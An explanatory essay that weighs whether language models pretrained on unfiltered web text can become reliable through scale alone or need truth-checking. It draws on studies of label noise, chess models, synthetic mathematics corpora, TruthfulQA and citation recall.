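# Whether language models trained on unfiltered web text can be reliable without truth-checking

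## What the two sides claim

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build these models in two stages. In the first and larger stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus, most of it copied from the public web. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but hasn't been trained to answer questions. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, human ratings and scored tasks.

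Nobody checks the web text for truth before pretraining, so it includes both medical textbooks and advertisements for miracle cures. One side expects a large enough model to tell fact from error by itself, because predicting text well requires knowledge of the world the text describes. The other side holds that a text predictor cannot tell them apart, and that reliability therefore requires truth-checking, which is any step that compares statements with evidence or known answers.

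### What the training objective rewards

Software first splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers written together as θ, to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

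T is the number of tokens in the corpus, x_t is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when the model assigned the actual token a probability of 1, 0.69 when it assigned 0.5, and 4.61 when it assigned 0.01.

Suppose that 100 web pages contain the words "The capital of Australia is". Seventy continue with "Canberra", which is right, and thirty with "Sydney", which is wrong. If a model given only those five words assigns probability q to Canberra and 1 − q to Sydney, its average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. At q = 0.99, it is 1.39, more than twice as high. If the counts were reversed, the best model would give Sydney 70 percent, because the loss depends on how often each answer appears rather than on which is true.

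In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining in general terms as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to data. In their account, the optimal base model matches the distribution of its training text exactly, so if that text contains errors, the model reproduces them at the same rate.

Real models use far more context than five words, though, which matters to the case for scale. Suppose fifty of the hundred pages are geography references that all have Canberra, and the other fifty are forum posts, twenty with Canberra and thirty with Sydney. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of page reduces its average loss from 0.61 to 0.34. The objective therefore rewards learning which sort of writer makes which sort of claim, but it doesn't determine which sort the model should imitate when a user asks about Australia.

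### What developers remove from the web

Serious developers do not train on wholly raw web text. FineWeb, an open corpus that Hugging Face released in 2024, is a typical example of how they process it. At release it held about 15 trillion tokens of English from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages. Hugging Face blocked addresses known for adult or malicious content, extracted the main text of each page, and kept pages that a language classifier scored as English. It then used simple rules to drop pages with heavy repetition or too few properly punctuated lines, and a matching algorithm to remove near-duplicates.

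Commercial laboratories disclose less. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news item on a model released in February 2025, lists three purposes of its data filtering: improving quality, removing personal information, and removing material that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

This kind of quality filter drops pages that look badly written, spammy or uninformative, but it doesn't check claims against evidence. It can keep a fluent article about a fraudulent cancer treatment and drop a garbled forum post that contains a correct remark. Filters that favour textbook prose probably raise the share of true statements as a side effect, because careful writers tend to check their facts. Removing duplicates also happens to cut exact copies of a hoax, but it leaves every reworded version.

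### Invented facts and repeated falsehoods

A model can be wrong in two different ways. One is hallucination, in which the model confidently makes up a false statement, whether or not its training text contained that error. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of a chatbot's statement that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He has never owned one. He guesses that the model blended him with another Gary, who illustrated a book with Henrietta in the title. If he is right, every part of the false claim came from the training text, though the claim itself need not have appeared there.

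An absorbed falsehood is a false statement that a model repeats because its training text asserted it. For example, many web pages have claimed that people use only ten percent of their brains. A model that repeats this error has fitted its corpus accurately rather than invented the claim.

The two failures need different remedies. Deleting every page with the brain myth would help with the brain myth but not with Henrietta. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models would generate errors even after training on error-free text. Public discussion tends to call both failures "hallucination", so people can easily offer evidence about one as though it settled the other.

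### Four measurable parts of reliability

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It does not determine the share answered wrongly, because a model can also abstain by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong is more accurate than one that gets 55 right, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 40. But most people who had to act on the answers without checking them would prefer the second model.

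OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reported both accuracy and what the company called a hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5 percent correctly and had a hallucination rate of 37.1 percent, so it abstained on almost none. Another model in the comparison got 47 percent right and 44 percent wrong, leaving 9 percent unanswered. These scores are now dated, but they show that accuracy alone is a poor summary because it doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. The term "hallucination rate" is also loose, since it covers all wrong answers, including those that repeat falsehoods absorbed in training.

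A model is well calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right, so about 80 percent of the answers it marks as 80 percent certain should be correct. A model can become more accurate while staying badly calibrated, and users may then find the remaining errors harder to notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes roughly this situation, in which AI tools may hallucinate less than before but still present their mistakes in polished, confident prose.

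The last part is consistency, which means whether a model gives the same answer when asked again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Three different answers are a warning sign even to someone who doesn't know the true date. Checking for consistency works much less well on falsehoods a model has absorbed from its training text. If nearly every page on a subject repeats the same mistake, a model can give that mistake every time, with high confidence.

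### Where checking can enter

Developers can apply truth-checking to the training text by comparing documents with evidence before pretraining, then dropping, correcting or labelling the false ones. They can also apply it to rewards during post-training, when a grader compares the model's answers with known answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. A grader that gives no credit for "I don't know" favours guessing.

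The third point for checking is the finished answer, which a person or program compares with an outside source before anyone relies on it. This often involves retrieval, which means fetching documents when the question is asked and giving them to the model to answer from. Marcus has this kind of check in mind when he complains about an AI-written biography of the American actor Harry Shearer, which called Shearer British and got the name of his character in *This Is Spinal Tap* wrong. Checking Shearer's Wikipedia page would have caught most of the mistakes within seconds.

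The two camps disagree about which of these checks a reliable system needs, and about whether it needs any.

### The claim for scale

The strong form of the claim is that a large enough model, trained only to predict unchecked text, will reliably give true answers. The weak form is that better prediction gives a model a more accurate picture of the world and so reduces its errors, but that getting it to answer truthfully takes further training.

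In a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made the best-known argument that predicting text teaches a model about the world. His argument can be reconstructed from the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Training a model to predict text amounts to compressing the text, and good compression has to exploit the text's regularities. Those regularities come from the process that produced the text, namely people living in and writing about a world, so Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world". A model that predicts well enough must therefore have learned some representation of that process, and the better it predicts, the more faithful the representation.

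He supported this with an experiment and a thought experiment. Some years earlier, OpenAI researchers had trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single unit in it that tracked whether a review was favourable. They had not trained the network to do this, but it was useful for prediction. In the thought experiment, the detective in a novel gathers everyone on the last page and begins to name the criminal. To predict the next word, a reader has to have followed the plot and the clues.

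Sutskever put the conclusion more bluntly to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel around the same time: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He also denied that imitation limits a model to the level of the people it imitates. He suggested that a good enough predictor could extrapolate from ordinary people to what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. If that works, a model might give better answers than the average answer in its corpus.

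This is a strong claim about understanding, which Sutskever kept separate from reliability. He told Huang that a pretrained model estimates how some random piece of internet text would continue from a given beginning, while a truthful assistant "requires additional training" from human teachers working together with AI. In his account, that second stage communicates how the developers want the model to behave, without adding new knowledge. NVIDIA's *AI Opener*, the chipmaker's own report of the event, also describes him making this distinction. So he attributes the knowledge to pretraining and a good part of the reliability to the later training. When Patel asked what would explain AI having little economic effect by 2030, an outcome Sutskever thought unlikely, he picked reliability, because users would still have to double-check everything.

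Two years later, OpenAI linked scale to truth more directly. In the GPT-4.5 announcement, it credited larger-scale unsupervised learning (learning from raw text without labelled answers) with "reduced hallucinations and more reliability across a wide range of topics". In the system card, a safety document released with the model, OpenAI stated that such scaling "increases world model accuracy, decreases hallucination rates". Both are claims of fewer errors, which is the weak form of the claim. OpenAI had also post-trained the model on human feedback.

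Other well-known supporters of scale spoke about capability in general, not truth in particular. A critical op-ed in Fortune (2025) cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocking "a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, still championing scale in May 2024. The strong form seems easier to find in critics' descriptions of the field than in developers' own words. For example, Marcus objects in *Humans versus Machines* to treating factual accuracy as something developers might "get for free with enough data".

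Sutskever has since become more doubtful about the existing approach. In November 2025, he told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this a very fundamental problem.

### The claim for checking

The strong form of the opposing claim is that no text predictor of any size can separate truth from falsehood, because it has no mechanism for doing so. The weak form is that language models will not be reliable enough on their own and need other systems to check them.

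Marcus has made both a strong and a weak claim about whether large language models check facts. Just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote in Communications of the ACM that these models "lack mechanisms for verifying truth" and called for ways to combine them with databases and reasoning tools from older kinds of AI. In his 2025 essay on the pet chicken, he makes the strong claim that such models never fact-check, and a few paragraphs later the weak claim that they cannot do it reliably and "on their own may never be able to".

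Marcus starts from the same fact as Sutskever, that the models learn the statistics of text, but draws the opposite conclusion. Shearer's name is close to the names of other entertainers in the model's internal space, and many of them are British, so "British actor" becomes a likely continuation. The method that correctly links Shearer with *Spinal Tap* also produces the false claim that he is British, and Marcus sees no record of facts inside the model that it could use to check either statement.

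Marcus told Leah Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that the weakness is old. In work he published in 1998, he trained small neural networks to copy their input, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so none of the training examples ended in 1. Marcus concluded that networks of this type do well close to their training examples without learning the rule behind them, and he holds that more data does not fix the core problem.

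The weak form of this claim partly agrees with Sutskever's position, since both men say that prediction alone is not enough to produce a trustworthy assistant. Sutskever expects further training of the same network to solve most of the problem, whereas Marcus wants separate components that store facts and reason over them.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which approaches the question from linguistics and AI ethics, urges developers to curate and document their datasets "rather than ingesting everything on the web", and to look for research directions other than ever larger models. The first remedy applies to the training text, although curation here covers much more than truth. The paper is better known for describing a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine,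 "without any reference to meaning". If that is accurate, a model has nothing it could compare with the world, and the strong form of the claim follows. Some philosophers have reached a similar conclusion, that chatbots are indifferent to truth.

Emily Bender stands by the description of language models in *Stochastic Parrots* but disputes what people have made of it. In a May 2026 post, she denies ever saying that "AI is a stochastic parrot". The phrase was an attempt to make vivid what large language models do when people use them to synthesize text. She has since also called such a system a "synthetic text extruding machine", without conceding any part of the argument for scale.

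In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (September 2026), Marcus granted that language models are "often spectacularly correct" but maintained that they are unpredictably wrong at other times and "never trustworthy", and that this is as true now as when ChatGPT came out. He wants developers either to make them more reliable or to start again with deterministic systems, which give the same output for the same input. Two months later, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he again called the models unreliable and allowed that "there is an argument that things are improving", though perhaps too slowly to justify the money.

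## Whether errors in web text cancel out

The best argument that a model can sort fact from error by itself doesn't require the model to understand anything. It rests on a claim about the pattern of errors in text:

1. True statements on a question agree with each other, because they describe the same world.
2. Errors scatter, because there are many ways to be wrong.
3. Training on prediction gives more probability to what recurs than to what varies.
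4. So a model's most likely answer tends to be true, even if most of its sources are wrong.

The argument that errors in web text cancel out applies only to scattered errors, which are wrong answers to the same question that disagree with each other, such as a dozen different wrong dates for the same event. It does not cover consistent falsehoods, which many documents repeat in the same form or derive from the same wrong rule.

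### A worked example

Suppose 100 web pages give a bridge's opening date, and forty are right and sixty are wrong. If the wrong pages are split evenly among six dates, each wrong date appears on ten pages. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right date a probability of 40 percent and each wrong date 10 percent, so its most likely answer is right. But if all sixty wrong pages give the same date, the model gives that date a probability of 60 percent, and its most likely answer is wrong.

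If k wrong answers are equally common, the right answer is the most common one whenever its share of the pages, p, exceeds (1 − p)/k, which simplifies to p > 1/(k + 1). The right date needs only a little over 14 percent of the pages if there are six wrong dates, but more than half if there is only one. A model can therefore favor the right answer by copying how often each answer appears, without detecting which one is true.

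Having the right answer on top doesn't guarantee that the model gives it. A model that draws its answers at random, according to its probabilities, would still name a wrong date 60 percent of the time. Developers control this with a setting called the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The table gives the chance that the model answers with the right date:

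| Temperature | Sixty wrong pages spread over six dates | Sixty wrong pages agree on one date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at a low temperature works somewhat like taking a vote among the model's sources. This makes the model more accurate when the sources make different errors, but less accurate when many of them make the same one.

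### Learning from mostly wrong labels

Early support for the argument came from experiments on image recognition. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images with many random labels added for each correct one. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their best network recognised 91 percent of clean test images after training with 100 random labels per correct one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network stayed above 85 percent with ten random labels per correct one.

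Suppose a digit has one correct label and 100 random ones. One random label in ten is right by luck, so about 11 of the 101 labels are right, while each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10. Training adjusts the network slightly towards the labels in each small batch of examples. The adjustments from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up.

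Cancelling out errors takes a lot of data. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. More capable networks also performed better. With 100 random labels for each correct one, the simplest network that Rolnick and colleagues tried reached only 40 percent accuracy. This is evidence in favour of scale, although it concerns resistance to scattered errors.

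The researchers also tested errors that favour one particular wrong digit. With 20 wrong labels for each correct one, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. They tested up to the point where the two were equally common, but not beyond it. They also assumed that errors come from a random process rather than an adversary, and that an error may depend on the correct digit but not on the individual picture.

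*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a later paper, proves the exact limit for evenly spread errors. Certain neural classifiers approach the best possible accuracy as their data grow, provided that the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. With one right date and six wrong ones, K is 7 and the limit is six wrong labels in seven, which matches the bridge example. The proof assumes that every wrong label is equally likely, which isn't true when people copy a mistake from each other.

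### Models that beat their sources

A more striking result comes from chess, where models outplayed everyone they had learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a free chess site, leaving out games by players above a chosen rating. The models were given only the moves and results, not the rules. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

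A model that perfectly minimises its loss reproduces the average of the move probabilities of the players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, this average can't do better than the best of those players. Lowering the temperature turns the average into a majority vote. Weak players mostly choose sensible moves, and their occasional blunders differ, so the vote removes many of them. Near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

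A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. They found support for this in common positions, where players' choices varied less as the rating limit rose. Better players seem to share their remaining weaknesses, so a majority vote among them would not remove those weaknesses.

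They also caution that their result concerns removing errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Sutskever's suggestion that a predictor could extrapolate to a person wiser than anyone in its corpus would need much more support than this result provides.

The same effect appears with written facts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 100 simulated sources wrote paragraphs about a fictional world. Each source knew 20 percent of the facts and got the rest wrong, for example by naming the wrong country or person. After further training on these paragraphs, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completed over 80 percent of the facts correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy was close to that of a single source.

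The simulation drew each source's errors independently, but Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often have the same misconceptions. They therefore ran a second experiment in which sources wrote more about subjects they knew well. With enough sources, the model got nearly everything right even when each source knew only 1 percent of the facts. Specialisation helps because it raises the share of correct statements on every subject. But this experiment also seems to have drawn each source's errors independently, so it doesn't directly test what happens when most sources share a misconception.

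### How far errors scatter on the real web

Measuring how errors are spread in real web text is hard because it requires knowing the right answers. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, measured this for two subjects on which they expected clean data. In 2011 they collected stock figures from 55 financial sites, and flight times and gates from 38 sites, including those of airlines and airports.

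Li and colleagues compared stock and flight data across websites and found that the sites gave more than one value for 70 percent of the items. About 30 percent of the correct values did not appear on a majority of sites. A correct value can still be the most common one without a majority, as long as the errors are scattered across different values. But more than 10 percent of the correct values were no more common than the alternatives, so choosing the most common value is unreliable for those items. Overall, that method gave the right answer for 91 percent of the stock items and 86 percent of the flight items. The study also found that some sites shared data, often of low quality, which is one way the same error can spread to many sites.

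The study's reference answers for stocks came from a vote among five well-known financial sites, so the count leaves out any mistake those sites shared. The figures are also old and cover only database entries. Prose about health or history could well contain more shared errors, because people repeat false claims that make good stories, and they have no such reason to repeat a wrong gate number. Still, the study supports the conclusion that errors differ between sites often enough to make voting useful, but not reliable.

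### Whether training favours truth beyond frequency

A bolder version of the argument claims that prediction favours true answers over false ones that are equally common. True answers often follow from a compact rule, such as the rules of algebra, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one. If training favours compact explanations, the model should give true answers more probability than their frequency alone would produce. Sutskever's account of prediction as compression suggests a similar conclusion.

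Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on synthetic mathematics. A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appeared twice in each of two training corpora, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

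Earlier studies usually compared the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. The bridge example shows why that can mislead. The right date, at 40 percent, easily beats any single wrong date at 10 percent, although the model has done nothing except copy frequencies. Krestnikov instead compared the correct answer with every wrong answer that the program could have produced:

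$$S = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

S is the correct answer's share, c is the probability the model gives the whole correct solution, and w₁ to wₙ are the probabilities it gives the n possible wrong versions. On average, n is about 12. Because each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, a model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50 percent, however many forms the mistake can take. A score above 50 percent means that training has raised the correct answer's share above its frequency in the data.

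#### Random errors and consistent rules

When the errors were random, the correct answer had a 59.0 percent share in an 86-million-parameter model. A second corpus from a different generator gave 59.4 percent at the same model size. The preference for correct answers is real but modest. Comparing the correct answer only with the one mistake in the corpus would have given 77.6 percent, and counting how often it beat that mistake, 87.4 percent.

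The result is less clear for smaller models, which scored below 50 percent on the main corpus, partly because they give probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training. On the second corpus, models with as few as 12 million parameters showed the preference for correct solutions. The preference also persisted when random errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four errors for each correct solution, a model that copied the training frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 20 percent, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1 percent.

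Against one consistent false rule, the preference disappeared. In the smaller models the correct answer held between 43.5 and 48.8 percent. The shortfall came mostly from the length of the answers, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings get more probability. Krestnikov then trained larger models, with a newer design, on new problems from the same kinds of generator:

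| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | Share of the correct answer, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| From a table, using one digit of the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 96.4–99.0% |

In the table of errors, each false answer was the true one plus an offset from a fixed list of ten, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. The corpus might, for instance, always add 3 when that number ended in 7. A model can learn such a pattern, and the share of the correct answer fell below 50 percent. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share returned to between 47.6 and 49.2 percent. The result therefore depended on whether the model could predict the error.

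In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still had a share of about 65 percent when compared only with the wrong answer used in the corpus, so its low overall share does not show a preference for falsehood. The overall share was low because the model also put probability on other wrong answers, which may reflect lower confidence in the correct one. Krestnikov had deleted the models' weights after testing and could not check this.

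#### The effect of unequal frequencies

When a false rule is consistent and more common than the correct one, a model usually favours it. In a corpus with 40 percent correct solutions and 60 percent consistent false ones, a model of 3.5 million parameters gave the false solution more probability in 72 percent of test pairs. With 20 percent correct and 80 percent false, it did so in 90 percent. Each problem had only one false version, so these pairwise counts were not distorted by false solutions being split among several versions. A model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would have favoured the false solution in every pair.

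Consistent errors also did more damage than random ones when the models wrote their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of new problems, against 35.5 percent for those trained with consistent errors. This gap may arise largely because random errors are spread across different wrong answers, as in the bridge example, but a user would notice it whatever the cause.

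Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by replacing names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs favoured the original in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs, so they did not filter out this falsehood either. He drew no conclusion from random replacements, because there are far too many possible wrong paragraphs to add up.

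#### What Krestnikov withdrew, and what remains open

Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version of the paper: that the preference for truth appears at every model size, that it grows with the length of the description a false system needs, and that accuracy falls below chance when errors are consistent. The main evidence for the link with description length was a jump in pairwise accuracy from 47 to 79 percent when a corpus used two false rules instead of one. Under the new measure, the correct answer's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. Nearly all of the apparent effect came from probability being split between two wrong answers. Compression may still explain the preference for truth over random errors, but the experiments don't measure compression.

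One consistent error also behaved differently from the others, and nobody has explained why. It altered only the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. The correct answer's share against this error was 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters.

Another experiment bears on the claim that true statements agree with each other. When Krestnikov added steps that checked a result against another area of mathematics, models favoured the correct solution more often. At 3.5 million parameters, they did so in 70.9 percent of pairs, up from 47.2 percent. Perhaps a false rule is easier to reject when it has to fit with everything else. If so, models would resist errors better in connected subjects such as physics than in isolated facts such as birthdays. But Krestnikov measured the effect only by pairwise accuracy, which his own work shows is unreliable when errors can take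 several forms.

The experiments are small. The largest model had 3.08 billion parameters, and training runs for models above a billion parameters covered less than half of their corpus. A model of an older design, similar in size to the 418-million-parameter model, showed hardly any preference for truth, so the effect may depend on the design. Synthetic algebra also lacks most of what surrounds a claim on the web, such as an author, a publisher and readers who object. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models. His results do count against the idea that learning to predict text produces a general preference for truth, since that preference should also have appeared when the competing false rules were simple.

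### Popular misconceptions

Popular misconceptions are the real-world equivalent of a consistent false rule. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They wanted to catch "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers with a high likelihood given the model's training text.

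The best model tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Like the popular wrong date for the bridge, this superstition is an error many people repeat, and only the large model had learned it.

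The scoring may have exaggerated the trend, because it counted empty answers as truthful and small models gave many of them. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't allow empty answers. A more serious objection is that Lin and colleagues chose the questions to trip up GPT-3. They wrote a set of questions, dropped those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then used that experience to write 380 more.

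Filtering the questions against GPT-3 must have lowered its score, but doesn't fully explain the pattern. A separate family of open models also did worse as size increased, although nobody had filtered the questions against it. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tests. The misconceptions therefore seem to have caused most of the difficulty. Lin and colleagues concluded that scaling alone was a less promising way to improve truthfulness than further training with a different objective.

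The decline with size did not last. In January 2025 the test's creators reported in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now often scored highest. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model, was probably close to human level on a new version with two choices per question. Post-training explains part of this, since base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability. But scores also seemed to rise with size among recent base models, though the creators were unsure whether this held for answers the models write themselves.

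This is evidence for the weak form of the claim for scale, and against a simple reading of the 2021 result. A plausible explanation is that the misconceptions in the test are famous. Many web articles correct the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a question about it may well be followed more often by a correction than by the myth. A model that uses the context of a question could then give the right answer by prediction alone. That would not help with a falsehood that few people have corrected.

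The multiple-choice version also had a flaw that could inflate scores. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6 percent without access to the question. For example, several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so a test-taker could rule them out. The test's creators introduced the two-choice version in response and found that nearly all models did better on it than on the old one, which suggests that models had not been exploiting the paraphrases much.

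The new version also contains clues to which answers are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. Without access to the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. According to the paper's project page, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. This is partly to be expected in a test about misconceptions, where the truth is often "no". *Judging by the Cover* also cites a language model that other researchers trained on the answer choices alone, which reached 83 percent accuracy.

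Public scores have become hard to interpret for other reasons. The best result on one leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9 percent, from a model with only eight billion parameters, so the list is very unlikely to include the strongest systems. The test's creators note that developers may target it, or similar questions, in post-training. The questions have been public since 2021, and copies of the answers may have entered later training text.

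A high score on TruthfulQA is now weak evidence that a model resists consistent falsehoods in general, because the model's developers may have corrected the particular falsehoods it tests. A better test would use falsehoods that nobody has corrected in advance, which researchers can create by retraining a model on false documents they wrote.

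## Facts the web states only rarely

When a hundred web pages give a bridge's opening date, their mistakes can cancel out, but when only one page gives it, a model has either memorized that page or has to guess. Much of what people might ask about, such as a private citizen's birthday or the title of a dissertation, appears on very few pages. Popular myths seldom grow up around such facts, so a model that gets one wrong has usually made up the answer.

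A larger model can memorize more of the facts that its training text states only a few times, and researchers have recently measured how much more. No model can memorize a fact that the text never states, and a theorem covers this case for models of every size.

### Recalling scholarly references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested recall by asking 38 models to list ten scholarly references, without commentary, on each of 24 topics ranging from broad to narrow. References suit this test because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. One group of topics began with education, which has almost six million works in the research catalogue OpenAlex, and ended with the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The researchers had no access to the models' training text, so they used these counts as a proxy for how often it covers each topic.

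An automated service, SourceVerify, looked up 8,913 references and compared their titles, authors, years, venues and identifiers with the records it found. Matching details raised a reference's score and contradictions lowered it. A language model gave each reference a second score for whether it was on topic, and the two scores were multiplied to give a quality between 0 and 1. Human reviewers agreed with SourceVerify on 94.4 percent of their ratings, and in every disagreement the service had failed to confirm a real paper. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so only the other four authors carried out the comparison with human reviewers.

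The main analysis used 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, all of a "dense" design in which every parameter takes part in every prediction. Their quality scores followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of catalogued works on the topic. The curve is steepest where quality is 0.5, and its slope there is a quarter of each coefficient. At that slope, a model ten times larger raises quality by 0.37, and a topic ten times rarer lowers it by 0.115.

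If a model scores 0.50 on a topic, those slopes imply that a model ten times as large would score 0.87 on it, and that the original model would score about 0.39 on a topic ten times rarer. The curve flattens towards the top, so the full equation gives the larger model 0.81, or 0.74 on the rarer topic. Straight lines fitted directly to the data are shallower, rising about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in size within the Llama family (Meta's open models) and 0.08 for each tenfold increase in topic frequency. The gain of 0.37 from a tenfold increase in size is therefore probably optimistic.

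The sigmoid predicts that doubling a model's size roughly makes up for a topic being ten times rarer. This is weaker evidence for scale than it appears, because the facts within a topic ten times rarer are not themselves ten times rarer. Smith and colleagues point out that new papers on a subject mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones, so the number of works on a topic is only a weak indication of how often the text repeats any one fact.

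The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Using their published coefficients, which are rounded, the result is about 33 trillion. Both figures are far beyond the sizes of the models used to fit the curve, so I would treat them as a rough indication that the rarest topics require much larger models, not as a forecast.

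Size and topic frequency together explain 60 percent of the variation in quality across the 16 models, and size alone explains 42 percent. Within single families of models, the two factors explain between 74 and 94 percent, although two of the four families had only three models each. Much of the remaining variation across all 16 must come from differences in training. For example, the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32, while the Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.05.

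### Why rare facts drop out first

Smith and colleagues explain the curve as a matter of signal and noise. A network has to store more facts than it has internal dimensions, so it stores them in directions that partly overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves fact i, it gets the fact itself plus some interference from all the others:

$$r_i = \langle v_i, v_i\rangle + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle v_i, v_j\rangle$$

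Here v_i is the direction that represents fact i, and the angle brackets measure the overlap between two directions. If the directions are nearly random, the typical overlap is about 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for facts, so quadrupling N halves the overlap. Repetition in the training text strengthens the first term, which is the signal. The model recalls a fact when its signal stands out from the interference, so a small model can recall facts that the text states frequently, while rare facts require a larger model with less interference.

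The data are consistent with this account, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Another result fits the account well. Among the references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. The larger model was more accurate about famous papers and also correctly recalled more of the obscure ones.

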